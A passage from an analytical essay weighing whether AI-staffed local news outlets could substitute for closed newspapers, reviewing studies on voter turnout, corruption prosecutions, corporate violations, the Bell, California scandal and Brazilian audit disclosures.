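Italy has something close to a historical parallel for AI-staffed newsrooms. From the mid-1980s, computerized typesetting and page layout made local pages much cheaper to produce, and newspapers opened local editions in many cities. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) followed 664 cities of more than 15,000 people from 1993 to 2010. Between municipal elections, the number of papers covering a city rose 1,021 times and fell 80 times, so the results almost entirely reflect cities gaining papers.

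Drago and colleagues estimated that a new source of local news raised turnout in municipal elections by 0.45 percentage points, or 45 votes per 10,000 eligible voters. They also estimated that a new print edition raised readership by 11 points and turnout by 0.47. This works out to 4.3 new voters per hundred new readers, close to the American figure of four from a century earlier. Both teams assumed that two people read each copy, and the similarity may be partly luck, but it suggests that turnout depends on how many people start reading local news rather than on how many newspapers a town has.

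The arrival of a paper also helped incumbents, raising the re-election rate of mayors who ran again by 10.76 percentage points. In Kentucky, by contrast, losing a paper seemed to help incumbents. Both results can be right, because coverage should help officials who do well and hurt those who don't. Drago and colleagues therefore checked how well the mayors governed, using the share of the revenue due to a city that it collected within the year. This share rose by 2.16 percentage points after a paper arrived, and by 4.66 points during terms in which the mayor could still run again. Mayors apparently worked harder when voters might hear about it and could reward them. A second measure of governance, how quickly cities paid their bills, was too imprecise to be useful. The researchers found no change in the age, sex, education or previous employment of the people elected, so the papers seem to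 have changed how mayors behaved more than who became mayor.

These gains came mainly from local papers rather than national ones, from print rather than online editions, and from papers already sold in the city rather than new titles. The first two differences were mostly not statistically significant, but all three are discouraging for a new website with no history in the town.

In France, an additional newspaper lowered turnout in local elections, according to Cagé's (2019) study of local dailies from 1944 to 2014, *Media competition, information provision and political participation*. Cagé estimated the fall in mayoral elections at about 0.3 points, the same size as the American gain. Most of the new papers' readers came from existing papers, which lost nearly 20% of their circulation and 19–35% of their journalists. The total number of journalists in the area did not rise, and some moved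 to the new paper, where they covered the same events as their former colleagues. Each paper published 25–32% less public affairs news.

The American, Italian and French results can be reconciled by looking at what each new paper added. Cagé distinguishes between a place's first newspaper, which gives people access to news, and a later one, which mainly adds competition. The large American effect came from first papers. In France most areas already had a newspaper, and another one split the readers and revenue that had supported a single larger newsroom. The fall in turnout was largest, at 0.6 points, in areas where people had similar backgrounds and presumably similar tastes. Italian cities usually had a newspaper already, but their new editions raised total readership. Cagé suggests this may be because Italian readers' tastes vary more, so a second paper could reach people the first had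 not. The cheaper production methods probably helped as well, since a publisher could add local pages without building a whole newsroom.

An AI-staffed outlet in a news desert would be more like the first newspaper in an American town. In a town that still has a newspaper, such as Ouray, it could be more like the new French papers. The outlet would not hire away the newspaper's reporters, but it could take some of the advertising that pays them.

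### The claim that closures cut turnout

Advocates usually state the case more strongly. Rebuild Local News writes in *Research on Local News* that 0.3 points "can translate to tens of thousands of additional voters" in a close statewide race. In a state with 10 million eligible voters, 0.3 points is 30,000 votes, but only if every community in the state gains a newspaper. The 0.3-point estimate also comes from before the age of radio. The television-era estimate for presidential elections, 0.1 points for a first daily newspaper, would give 10,000 votes, and its margin of error includes zero.

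Tim Franklin of the Medill school similarly said that turnout and the number of candidates in local elections fall in news deserts, according to Audacy's *News deserts widen as newspapers continue to close*. The American studies of candidates, in Kentucky and California, were not done in news deserts. The *Enquirer* was still covering the Kentucky suburbs, and the California papers were still publishing, though with fewer staff. Losing the last paper could well have a larger effect, but these studies did not measure it.

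Some newer work tests the claim more directly. Libert (2025), in *The Future of Democracy is at Risk*, a master's thesis, examined municipal elections in 45 Illinois counties from 2005 to 2023 and found that turnout fell with each local newspaper lost. The elections and period are the relevant ones, but local decline could have caused both the lower turnout and the newspaper losses. Simpson (2019), in a thesis at Oxford, linked American closures since 2004 to lower turnout in presidential and congressional elections. *Changes in the News Industry and Its Impact on Local News Production* (2025), a dissertation on newspapers bought by investment firms, found that the papers cut their coverage of local politics and that turnout in local elections fell. Since those papers stayed open, the result supports the second premise of the argument for substitution, that reporting itself matters.

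The British government's figure is harder to believe. *UK gov report links local newspaper circulation and voter turnout* (Tobitt, 2020) reports that a consultancy working for the government found turnout was 0.37 percentage points higher for each percentage point of growth in a local daily's circulation. By the American estimates, a one-point rise in circulation would raise readership by two points and turnout by about 0.08 points. The British figure is more than four times that, probably because places where many people buy a local paper also have more residents who would vote anyway.

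Losing a town's only daily newspaper probably lowers turnout somewhat, particularly in elections that television doesn't cover. Nobody has measured the size of this effect well for municipal elections, and the evidence that closures reduce the number of candidates comes from two small studies. On this evidence, a new outlet that fully restored a closed paper's effect on turnout might add between a handful and a hundred votes in a town of 10,000.

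Closures may also change how people vote. Darr, Hitt and Dunaway (2018) compared similar communities with and without a closure and found less split-ticket voting (choosing different parties for different offices) where a paper had closed. *When newspapers go, partisanship grows and lies are believed* (Dudley, 2026) describes a June 2026 study in which people who lost their local paper also followed mainstream national news less and turned to partisan sources. Voters who rely on party labels may keep turning out but pay less attention to what a particular official has done.

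## Corruption and corporate violations

When a newspaper closes, officials may also become more willing to take bribes, because fewer people are likely to find out. Corruption is harder to measure than interest rates or votes because officials hide it, so researchers can count only the cases that someone has caught. The leading American study, Matherly and Greenwood's *No News is Bad News* (*MIS Quarterly*, 2024), counts federal prosecutions and found about 7% more corruption cases in court districts that had lost a major daily newspaper.

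### Federal cases after a major daily closes

Matherly and Greenwood used court records to count the corruption-related charges that prosecutors filed from 1996 to 2018 in each of the 94 federal court districts, some of which cover a whole state. They found 179,367 charges against 125,094 defendants in 91,888 cases, or about 42 cases a year in the average district. They also identified 65 closures of major dailies, leaving out smaller papers because these rarely have the money for investigations. To check that the closed papers had covered corruption, they searched the archives of 50 of them. About 1.1% of the articles contained the word "corruption", compared with 0.4% in the other newspapers in the same database.

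Their regression is a difference-in-differences across districts:

log(cases per resident) = β × Closure + district effects + year effects

*Closure* equals 1 from the year after a district loses a major daily. The district effects remove lasting differences between places, and the year effects remove changes that happened everywhere. Because the outcome is a logarithm, a small β is approximately a percentage change. Matherly and Greenwood dropped four island territories that had few cases, leaving 90 districts over 23 years.

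The table compares the estimates in their accepted manuscript with the figures Greenwood and his employer have given since publication. The 95% margins of error for the manuscript's estimates are calculated from the standard errors. The later figures appear in both a George Mason University article (2024) and *When Local Newspapers Die, Corruption Festers* (2025), Greenwood's article for Columbia Journalism Review (CJR).

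| Increase after a closure | Manuscript | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Charges | 6.8% ± 5.3 | 6.9% |
| Defendants | 6.0% ± 4.9 | 6.8% |
| Cases | 7.3% ± 5.0 | 7.4% |

The two sets differ by much less than the margins of error. In the average district, 7% is about three extra cases a year.

Matherly and Greenwood also ran an *event study*, which estimates the gap between the two groups of districts separately for each year before and after a closure. The bond study lacked these year-by-year figures. A selection of the estimates for cases, relative to the year of the closure, looks like this:

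| Year | Difference in cases |
|---|---|
| 5 years before | −1.7% ± 6.0 |
| 3 years before | +0.2% ± 4.4 |
| 1 year before | +0.7% ± 3.4 |
| 1 year after | +3.2% ± 4.7 |
| 3 years after | +7.8% ± 4.4 |
| 5 years after | +10.7% ± 9.0 |
| 8 years after | +13.9% ± 7.4 |

None of the estimates for the years before a closure differed significantly from zero, so corruption does not seem to have been rising already in the districts that lost a paper. Cases rose gradually after a closure, so a district that lost its paper in 2000 might still have been changing in 2010, which would make it a poor benchmark for a district that lost its paper that year. A method that avoids such comparisons gave a slightly larger increase in cases, 8.9%.

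As in the bond study, a local shock in the year of the closure could still explain the results. A housing collapse in 2008, for example, could have closed a struggling newspaper and also left behind mortgage frauds that prosecutors charged over the next few years. Matherly and Greenwood added controls for local economic conditions and other factors, and the results held.

Matherly and Greenwood also repeated the analysis in Brazil, where 65 dailies closed between 2011 and 2021 in 14 of the 26 states. Brazil's comptroller general keeps a register of companies and people whom the state has barred from public contracts for corrupt dealings with officials. New entries rose by about 13% after a closure, which just misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and by 24% to 28% from the third year onward. They offer this as some protection against the concern that newspapers do not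 close at random, but closures in Brazil are not random either. In both countries, an economic slump could close papers and also tempt officials into corruption.

### What counted as corruption

The offences in the American count include bribery, embezzlement, fraud, schemes to defraud and interference with commerce, all of which people outside government also commit. Prosecutors charge officials who extort money from contractors with interference with commerce, for instance, but they bring the same charge against people who rob shops. The main text of the article describes no step that limits the count to officials, and the totals suggest that many of the defendants were not officials. According to George Mason University's article, corruption cases in the Northern District of Illinois, which includes Chicago, involved more than 1,700 officials from 1976 to 2012. That is about 46 a year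 in a district well known for corruption, whereas the average district in Matherly and Greenwood's data had 58 defendants a year.

A second list of offences, from earlier research by Cordis and Milyo, gave similar results, so the finding does not depend on one choice of charges. But if much of the count is ordinary fraud, some of the 7% may be unrelated to local government.

The size of the districts is also a problem. Other papers and television stations remained after every closure. If a closed daily had served a quarter of its district's people, and the whole 7.3% increase came from that quarter, cases there would have had to rise by about 29% (7.3 ÷ 0.25). That is possible, but it is a large effect to attribute to one newspaper.

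### Corruption committed and corruption detected

Even a perfect count of corrupt officials in court would leave out those nobody caught. What the researchers observe is a product:

cases = corruption committed × share that investigators detect and prosecutors charge

A newspaper can affect both terms. It may deter officials, which lowers the first, and it may expose them, which raises the second. When it closes, then, cases could go either way. Suppose that a district has 100 corrupt schemes and that 40 of them end in a federal case. After its newspaper closes, several things might happen:

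| | Schemes | Share charged | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the closure | 100 | 40% | 40 |
| More corruption, fewer tips for investigators | 110 | 36% | 40 |
| More corruption, same detection | 108 | 40% | 43 |
| Same corruption, more detection | 100 | 43% | 43 |

In the second row, corruption rises by 10%, but the court records show no change. In the last two rows, the court records show a rise of about 7%, though corruption rises in only one of them.

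Matherly and Greenwood argue that their estimate is conservative because charges always undercount corruption. But the estimate is too low only if investigators catch a smaller share of schemes after a newspaper closes. If the share stays the same, the percentage change is accurate, and if it rises, the estimate is too high. A fall seems more plausible, because reporters sometimes give investigators their first lead. The share could also rise, since a clerk with incriminating documents who would have called a reporter might call the FBI instead, and officials who think nobody is watching may be careless about hiding their schemes.

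The researchers checked in several ways whether prosecutors had changed their behavior. They first repeated the analysis with drug crimes, the most common kind of federal case, which should have no connection with local newspapers. The number of drug cases did not change after newspapers closed, so it is unlikely that federal prosecutors in those districts became more aggressive overall, but they could still have shifted toward fraud and corruption.

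They also checked whether punishments had become lighter, which could mean that prosecutors had begun to charge more minor offences. Average prison terms, probation and fines did not change significantly. Current and former federal prosecutors, interviewed anonymously, said that corruption is always a high priority, that most of their cases come from the FBI and other agencies, and that an office could hardly step up its corruption work because a local newspaper had closed. The interviews help in judging whether prosecutors deliberately changed their policy, but they are less useful for judging whether tips increased, since a prosecutor who receives finished referrals from the FBI may not know whether its agents are hearing from more informants.

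In a later CJR article, Greenwood reports that after a newspaper closed, prosecutors became more likely to offer plea deals instead of taking corruption cases to trial, perhaps because nobody was keeping up public pressure. George Mason University reports the opposite, that cases became more likely to go to trial. Either account weakens the claim that only officials' conduct changed, because both describe a change in how cases proceed through the courts.

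### Why cases might rise

Matherly and Greenwood considered three ways a newspaper closure could increase corruption. Less honest people might run for office when nobody examines their records. Sitting officials might face less scrutiny. Or officials might only believe they face less scrutiny, even though law enforcement usually uncovers corruption through its own investigations and newspapers mostly publicize the cases afterwards.

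They found no support for the first two explanations. According to Greenwood's article, neither the number of freedom-of-information requests nor the number of news articles mentioning officials had a meaningful connection with the number of corruption cases. They lean toward the third but acknowledge that they lack strong evidence for it.

If the harm came from lost reporting, as the second premise of the argument for substitution holds, we would expect more corruption cases where more reporting had disappeared. The study did not find that pattern. This is not decisive, because counts of requests and articles across a whole court district are crude measures of what happens in any one city hall. Still, the bond study had at least some evidence that the loss of reporters mattered, in the smaller effect of mergers, while the corruption study has no equivalent evidence.

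### More prosecutions as good news

Other researchers treat a rise in prosecutions as a success. Usher and Kim-Leffingwell (2024), in *How Loud Does the Watchdog Bark?*, reasoned that if newspapers act as watchdogs, more journalism should lead to more prosecutions and less journalism to fewer. They counted federal prosecutions for abuse of the public trust by federal, state and local officials, a measure closer to what most people mean by corruption than Matherly and Greenwood's count. *The impact of nonprofit news* (2023), from the American Journalism Project, which funds nonprofit outlets, quotes Usher's reason for interpreting prosecutions this way: "Evidence of the check is the only evidence we have of the system working."

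Usher and Kim-Leffingwell studied all 94 districts from 2003 to 2019 and found no statistically significant relationship between newspaper employment and corruption prosecutions. But prosecutions were more common in districts where newspapers had higher circulation. They also rose after a nonprofit news outlet opened, and were more common where such outlets received more money from donors. The Journalist's Resource summarizes the study in *Public corruption prosecutions rise where nonprofit news outlets flourish, research finds*.

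This partly conflicts with Matherly and Greenwood, who found more prosecutions after the loss of a newspaper. A rise in prosecutions would be a good sign in one study and a bad sign in the other. But newspaper employment, Usher and Kim-Leffingwell's closest measure to the loss of a newsroom, showed no clear link to prosecutions. Their findings on circulation and nonprofits could have other causes. A big corruption scandal sells newspapers, and donors may fund investigative outlets in places where they already suspect that officials are corrupt. Matherly and Greenwood found no link between new nonprofit outlets and their own, broader count of prosecutions.

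Both patterns could also be real. *Fewer newspapers means good news for corrupt public officials* (Swaleheen and Borgia, 2023) examined the separate effects of the number of newspapers and the number of readers in the United States from 1978 to 2008. It concluded that more newspapers deter corruption, while a larger readership helps to expose it and leads to more convictions. If so, losing a newspaper could raise the number of cases by weakening deterrence, while a slow loss of readers could lower it by weakening exposure. We could then learn little from a rise or fall in prosecutions unless we also knew which influence was stronger in that place.

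Meghan Rubado, who led the study of California mayoral races but was not involved in this one, suggested to The Journalist's Resource that officials may take an independent nonprofit less seriously than a traditional newspaper. They may therefore feel less pressure to behave well when it covers them. If so, such an outlet might expose corruption without deterring much of it.

Settling this question would require a measure of wrongdoing that does not depend on who investigates it, and official crime records may not provide one. *As local newspapers disappear, police accountability suffers* (Richter, 2026) describes University at Buffalo research that links the decline of local newspapers to weaker checks on the police. Joshua Khavis, a professor there, argues that public agencies may find it easier to misreport crimes and causes of death when there is no newspaper. Studies of companies come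 closest to providing an independent measure.

### Violations by companies

Local newspapers also report on factories, mines and shops, whose owners may cut corners when nobody is watching. *When the local newspaper leaves town*, by Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, covers 10,647 facilities belonging to 1,383 publicly listed companies between 2000 and 2017. Its data came from Violation Tracker, a database of federal agencies' penalties of $5,000 or more against companies. More than half of the 26,450 violations concerned workplace safety.

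The study counted only dailies that actually shut, which left 33 closures affecting 1,357 facilities. It compared these facilities with others in the same state over the three years before and the three years after each closure. Violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%, so the researchers concluded that the violations had also become more serious.

Those percentages are misleading. At least 90% of facilities have no violation in a given year, and zero has no logarithm, so Heese and colleagues used log(1 + violations) and log(1 + penalties in dollars). With so many zeros, the coefficients of 0.0106 and 0.1519 no longer read as percentage changes. A facility that goes from no violations to one adds log 2, or 0.69, to the first measure. If it pays the median penalty, about $15,400, it adds 9.64 to the second. Dividing each coefficient by the matching jump gives

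0.0106 ÷ 0.69 = 0.015

0.1519 ÷ 9.64 = 0.016.

Both results fit a rise of about 1.5 percentage points in the yearly chance that a facility receives a penalty, with no change in the size of the typical penalty. Since 5% to 10% of facilities have a violation in a given year, this is a relative increase of 15% to 30%, much larger than the 1.1% figure.

The average newspaper closure probably adds much less in penalties than the $1.2 million that Heese and colleagues attribute to it. That figure matches 15.2% of the mean yearly penalty per facility ($197,851), multiplied by the 41 facilities that an average closure affected. A few very large fines, one of them over $2.6 billion, account for most of the mean. A rise of 1.5 percentage points in the yearly chance of a penalty at 41 facilities comes to about two extra penalties in three years, which would total roughly $30,000 if both were of median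 size.

Some persuasive checks suggest that reporting itself mattered. The increase occurred mainly at facilities of companies with above-median local newspaper coverage. These facilities often operate in the same county as those of less prominent companies, so a declining local economy should have affected both. The increase was also larger where the closed paper had been the only one. When Heese and colleagues added 121 mergers, switches from daily to weekly publication and moves to online only, the effect shrank, much as borrowing costs rose less after mergers.

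Other checks are weaker. Heese and colleagues used the spread of Craigslist as an instrument for newspaper closures, as Gao and colleagues did in their study of bonds, but Craigslist's arrival raised the chance of a closure by less than half a percentage point. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is about 3.4, and economists generally want at least 10. The resulting estimates are more than 180 times the main ones. The instrument test uses three-year totals, so its outcomes are not quite the same, but that can't explain a gap of this size. In another test, the researchers assigned closures to random years and called the average result close to zero, but for penalties it was −0.108, which is not very close to zero compared with the real estimate of 0.152.

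Like the court records, Violation Tracker includes only offences that somebody caught. But Heese and colleagues found that after newspapers closed, there was no significant change in the number of inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that enforces workplace safety. The extra violations therefore do not seem to come from more frequent inspections.

They also examined toxic emissions, which large industrial facilities must report to the Environmental Protection Agency every year. At the 862 facilities that appear in both datasets, reported emissions rose by about 18% after a newspaper closed. Most of these emissions are legal, and the companies do their own reporting. But the figures don't depend on inspectors catching violations, and a company that felt unwatched would have more reason to underreport than to exaggerate. This is the best evidence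 that a newspaper's closure can change what people do, not only what investigators find.

Some evidence also suggests that detection falls. Matherly and Greenwood cite a 2021 working paper by Jiang and Kong, who found that regulators or others were less likely to discover polluters after a local newspaper closed. Newspapers do sometimes expose companies. In 2003 the *Rocky Mountain News* in Denver reported on fraud at Qwest, a local telecommunications company, and the Securities and Exchange Commission took action against it a year later. If Jiang and Kong are right, and the same holds for officials, the true increase in corruption would be larger than 7%.

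### The first premise and corruption

The extra federal cases seem most likely to reflect more wrongdoing. Corporate emissions, a measure that does not depend on anyone detecting a violation, also rose after closures, and the court districts showed no trend in cases beforehand. But the corporate findings concern factory managers rather than public officials, and the corruption count probably includes many people who never held office. The first premise, that closures caused the harm, is therefore plausible for corruption but less well supported than for the cost of revenue bonds. The size of the effect is very uncertain.

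It is also unclear how much of this applies to places where AI-staffed outlets might replace a newspaper. Matherly and Greenwood deliberately chose newspapers large enough to do investigative reporting. A county that has just lost a weekly with two reporters may have lost very little of that reporting, and neither Matherly and Greenwood nor Heese and colleagues measured what happens to corruption in such counties.

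## How a newspaper restrains officials

Researchers have measured what happened after newspapers closed, but they know less about how the papers had kept officials in check. This matters because an AI-staffed outlet may be good at some ways of restraining officials and poor at others.

### Voters, prosecutors and lenders

The most familiar way a newspaper restrains officials is by informing voters. A resident who reads that the mayor's brother-in-law won the paving contract can vote for somebody else. This works only at election time.

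The threat of a story can restrain officials before they do anything wrong. A mayor who expects a reporter to ask about a contract may give it to the lowest bidder. Deterrence is hard to study because when it works there is no scandal or story, so a newspaper that deters officials well may seem to have little to report.

Reporters can also alert prosecutors and auditors, although Matherly and Greenwood point out that investigators usually find corruption on their own. Publicizing a case afterwards can matter as much as discovering it. An official can wait out one bad story more easily than weekly coverage that continues until the council or a prosecutor acts.

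Publicity can curb abuses even where the courts fail to. *The Political Economy of Mass Media* (Prat and Strömberg, 2011), a survey of economic research, describes an investment fund in Russia that lobbied British and American newspapers to write about companies that were abusing their shareholders. The extra coverage made the companies more likely to reverse the abuse.

Lenders use newspapers mainly as a source of facts about a town's finances. Gao and colleagues note that local investors do much of the trading in municipal bonds, so many lenders may read the same paper as voters. But a lender can act on a story that nobody else has read, so an outlet with a small audience might meet lenders' needs long before it affected an election.

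### Why informed voters get more from officials

Prat and Strömberg's survey includes a mathematical model of the link between news and public spending. An official has a budget, B, to divide between public services and personal gain. Voters belong to groups, such as neighborhoods, and the official can spend more on one group than on another. A share, s, of the voters in each group is informed and can see how good the services have been. The rest vote according to how much they happen to like the official.

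Better services become steadily more expensive, so providing a level e costs the official ½e² per resident. There are two terms. The official spends nothing on services in the second, because no election follows it, and so re-election is worth the whole budget, B. In the first term the official raises e until the cost of a little more equals the value of the votes it would win:

cost of a little more service = e

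value of the extra votes = s × B

Ignoring scaling constants, spending on a group therefore settles at e = s × B. Only informed voters respond to better services, so the official has no reason to spend more on the others. If the informed share of a neighborhood falls from 40% to 30% and B stays the same, service there falls by a quarter.

Voters expect this spending, and they judge an official's ability by whether services are better or worse than expected. An official who cut back would look incompetent, so officials keep spending. Informed voters can also tell able officials from less able ones, and they re-elect the able ones more often.

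The informed share depends on how many people follow the news and how thoroughly the news covers the subject. Suppose 40% of a town reads a newspaper that covers the water department well enough for half its readers to learn how the department is doing. The informed share is 0.4 × 0.5 = 20%. An AI-staffed outlet might cover the department so fully that every reader learns this, but if only 5% of the town reads it, the informed share is 5%. With these invented numbers, the outlet would inform a quarter as many people as the newspaper did.

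Prat and Strömberg cite some good evidence that officials favor the informed. As radio spread across the United States before the Second World War, governors gave more relief money to counties where more households owned a radio. An increase of one standard deviation in radio ownership raised relief spending per person by about 9%. The result held when Strömberg used soil conductivity and woodland, which affect radio reception, as instruments for ownership. Besley and Burgess found that Indian state governments matched food distribution and disaster relief more closely to need where newspaper circulation was higher. Papers in local languages accounted for the effect.

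More news does not always help. Officials may neglect whatever reporters ignore, and newspapers prefer dramatic subjects, so a volcanic eruption may draw money that would have done more good in a drought. Earlier work by Prat showed that if voters can see a decision long before its results, officials may choose what looks sensible over what they privately know to be better. Sweden, which has the world's oldest freedom-of-information law, keeps documents about a decision closed until officials have carried it out. An outlet that publishes every committee remark could encourage such caution, though Prat and Strömberg treat these cases as exceptions.

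The model also applies only to officials who want votes. A city manager appointed by the council never faces an election, so what the manager has to fear needs a different explanation.

### The exposure chain

Officials considering a dishonest gain may compare it with what they stand to lose. In the simplest version, an official takes a gain g if

g > p × L

where L is the loss if the wrongdoing comes out and p is the chance that it will. Wrongdoing must pass through four links, which may be called the *exposure chain*, before it costs the official anything. Evidence of it must be within the outlet's reach, someone must notice it, people must believe the story, and someone must act on it. Each link has a probability that assumes the earlier ones have held, so p is the product of all four.

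The numbers below are invented. They compare a traditional newspaper with an outlet that reads every public record but that few people believe.

| Link | Newspaper | Outlet that reads every record |
|---|---|---|
| Within reach | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Noticed | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Believed | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Acted on | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| All four (p) | 0.08 | 0.029 |

A newspaper could find more of the wrongdoing than software could, because its reporters talk to people and much corruption never appears in a public record. Reporters miss more than half of what they could find, while software that reads everything misses little of what it could find. But this advantage does not make up for the software's weakness elsewhere.

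Suppose exposure would cost an official $500,000 in lost salary, pension and legal fees. With the newspaper in town, the official would turn down any bribe below 0.08 × $500,000 = $40,000. With the other outlet, the limit is $14,400. The official would therefore refuse a contractor's $30,000 bribe with the newspaper in town but accept it with the other outlet.

Because the links multiply, the outlet gains most by improving the weak ones. If it noticed everything in the records instead of 90%, p would rise only from 0.029 to 0.032. If people believed it as readily as they believed the newspaper, p would double to 0.058. If it also had the newspaper's reach, p would be 0.144, well above the newspaper's figure. An AI-staffed outlet could therefore outperform a newspaper, but only if it also had reporters' sources and readers' trust.

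Under the rule, a small yearly chance of exposure matters more when the wrongdoing continues. A manager who overpays himself for ten years risks exposure every year. If the years were independent, his chance of being exposed at least once would be 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 57%, with the newspaper and about 25% with the other outlet. They are probably not independent, since a reporter who overlooked the overpayment once may well overlook it again.

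Officials also act on what they believe p to be, which may be wrong. Matherly and Greenwood suspect that officials misjudge it when a newspaper closes. Likewise, a new outlet will not deter officials who have never heard of it or don't take it seriously, however good its reporting is.

The loss L also varies. Brazilian mayors may serve only two consecutive terms, so only a first-term mayor can lose re-election. Ferraz and Finan (2010), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used government audits to show that mayors who could still be re-elected misappropriated 27% fewer resources than mayors who could not. The difference was larger in places where people had less access to information. This fits the rule poorly, because an election should deter a mayor more where voters are likely to hear of wrongdoing. Perhaps better-informed places restrain all their mayors, so the prospect of re-election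 adds less. The Italian mayors fit the rule better, since their tax collection improved more after a newspaper arrived if they could run again.

### Bell, California

Bell is a small city and one of the poorest in Los Angeles County. In July 2010, Gottlieb and Vives (2010) reported in the *Los Angeles Times* that its chief administrative officer, Robert Rizzo, had a salary of $787,637. The police chief earned $457,000, and council members received about $100,000 a year for part-time work. Rizzo's total compensation was $1.5 million a year, according to Poynter (2011).

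Residents had long suspected the council of corruption. But when they asked about Rizzo's pay, he gave them falsified documents, Gottlieb told the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. No reporter was checking, and Nieman Reports' *The Beat Goes On* notes that the *Times* had cut its budget and no longer covered smaller cities day to day.

The two reporters were covering the neighboring city of Maywood, which had laid off all its employees and hired Bell to run its services, when they learned that the district attorney was investigating high salaries in Bell. They also heard that Rizzo might be earning $300,000 to $400,000. According to Fox and Hounds Daily's *The Story Of How The Bell Scandal Broke* (2010), they went to City Hall and asked for the contracts. Adweek's *The Story Behind the Story of Bell* reports that the city clerk later invited them to meet Rizzo in a hall at a city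 park, where the city would hand over documents. Gottlieb credited California's public records law, saying of the officials, "They couldn't lie to us."

Of the four links, noticing was the main one missing. The contracts were public records, so a newspaper could get them, though Rizzo had kept them from residents. People already suspected the truth, so belief was not an obstacle, and once the story appeared they quickly protested at public meetings and then voted out the entire council. PBS NewsHour's *2 reporters win Pulitzer for exposing corruption on steroids in California* reports that authorities arrested eight current and former officials, whom they accused of mishandling more than $5.5 million. The reporters kept covering the scandal, and nearly a month after the first story Gottlieb said it was "nowhere near dead."

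Bell is limited evidence that newspapers uncover corruption, because the district attorney was already looking into council pay and might have brought charges without the *Times*. The newspaper's clearest contribution was to tell residents the figures and keep up the pressure. One case also cannot show how often a regular reporter would have prevented such a problem, because cities whose officials behaved well under scrutiny don't make the news.

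An AI-staffed outlet would probably not have caught Rizzo by reading the council's records. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Timeline Bell*, a judge found that the council had never approved the police chief's contract and that Rizzo and his assistant had planned to keep it secret. Software that asked the city for salary records could have received the same false figures that residents got. But regular records requests, with a person comparing the answers to the budget, might have raised questions years earlier.

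### Published audits in Brazil

In Bell, the story reached people who could act on it. Brazil offers a way to test how much that depends on local media, because its federal government began publishing information about corruption in randomly chosen municipalities in 2003. Ferraz and Finan studied the results in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008).

Officials chose the municipalities by lottery. Between 10 and 15 auditors spent about ten days in each one, checking how the local government had used federal money. They looked at accounts and building sites and heard complaints from residents. The government posted a summary of the findings online and sent it to the media. Ferraz and Finan counted the violations that suggested corruption, such as rigged contracts, inflated prices and missing money. They then compared municipalities that had the same number of violations, some with audits released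 before the October 2004 elections and others with audits released afterwards. Their sample contained 373 first-term mayors.

On average, the audits had no clear effect on re-election. Re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower where the audit came before the election, well within the margin of error. But the average mixes mayors who had done better than voters expected with mayors who had done worse. In the researchers' preferred estimate, publishing an audit with two violations reduced the mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 points, and one with three violations reduced it by about 14, from a usual rate of around 40%. This estimate leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them cuts the effect of each violation by almost half, and the effect is no longer statistically significant.

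The results for local radio are stronger. Few Brazilians outside the largest cities read newspapers, and AM stations were the main source of political news in smaller towns. The table gives the change in a mayor's chance of re-election, in percentage points, when the audit appeared before the election.

| | No violations | Three violations |
|---|---|---|
| No local radio station | −5.9 | −3.7 |
| One local radio station | +17.0 | −16.1 |

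After the audits, voters rewarded honest mayors and punished corrupt ones in towns with a radio station, but little changed for either in towns without one. The reward and the punishment in towns with a station only approach statistical significance (p = 0.09 for each), but the estimate of how much a station increased the penalty per violation is significant at the 1% level. The lottery did not decide which towns had radio, so some other feature of those towns could be responsible. When Ferraz and Finan allowed the effect of the audits to vary with characteristics such as education, urbanization and political competition, the radio effect became larger.

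Government audits had already found the corruption, so local radio must have mattered afterward, when people heard the findings, believed them and voted accordingly. Rival candidates also helped spread the findings. In the small city of Viçosa, the mayor's challenger publicized the audit with pamphlets and a large screen downtown, and won by 200 votes. An AI-staffed outlet could easily summarize an audit, but this evidence suggests the summary would change little unless it reached people as widely as the radio did.

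### Telling voters directly

If information is what matters, giving voters the facts directly should work without the media. Dunning, Grossman and 27 colleagues tested this in Metaketa I, a set of coordinated experiments (*Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, 2019). Separate teams ran one trial each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico, and two in Uganda. A seventh trial, planned for India, never took place.

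Within two months of an election, the teams gave randomly chosen voters accurate, nonpartisan information about the incumbent or the incumbent's party, using flyers, text messages or videos. The information covered topics such as misspent money, the quality of public services and legislators' attendance. Most teams had asked voters beforehand what they believed, so the researchers could separate good news from bad. They also committed in advance to how they would analyze the data and to publishing the results whatever they were.

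Across 24,007 observations, neither good nor bad news measurably changed how people voted or whether they turned out. The estimated increase in the incumbent's support was 0.6 percentage points after good news and 0.4 after bad news, each with a 95% margin of error of about 3 points. The researchers reran the analysis in thousands of reasonable ways, and fewer than 1% produced a significant effect on vote choice.

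The trials' results are closer to those of the Brazilian audits than they seem. The trials could reliably detect only changes of about five votes in a hundred or more. In Ferraz and Finan's full sample, each additional violation reduced the mayor's margin of victory by 3.4 points, or 1.7 votes in a hundred in a two-candidate race. A shift that small could unseat quite a few mayors in close races, but the trials would probably have missed it.

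Voters in the main trials also received the information privately, through flyers and messages. A voter who hears about a corrupt mayor on the radio knows that the neighbors have heard too, and can talk to them about it. Three teams tried presenting the information in public. In those trials, good news about incumbents had a large effect, though most of that effect came from one study, and bad news still had no effect.

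Dunning and colleagues trace the failure to voters' beliefs. Voters received the information, although some did not understand it well, but on average it did not change their opinion of how honest or hardworking the politicians were. The exposure chain therefore broke after the facts had been made available and noticed. In an exploratory analysis, it made no difference whether voters found the source credible, so trust may not be enough to make a new outlet effective. However, a single message before an election is a weak substitute for years of coverage, and voters in these countries may respond differently from voters in an American town.

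### Regular coverage and how hard legislators work

The best evidence on regular coverage comes from research on members of Congress. Districts with plenty of press coverage may differ from others in many ways, so Snyder and Strömberg (2010), in *Press Coverage and Political Accountability*, looked for differences in coverage that had nothing to do with politics. They used the overlap between congressional districts and newspaper markets. A newspaper whose readers mostly live in one district has good reason to write about that district's representative, while one whose readers are spread over ten districts will write little about any of the ten representatives.

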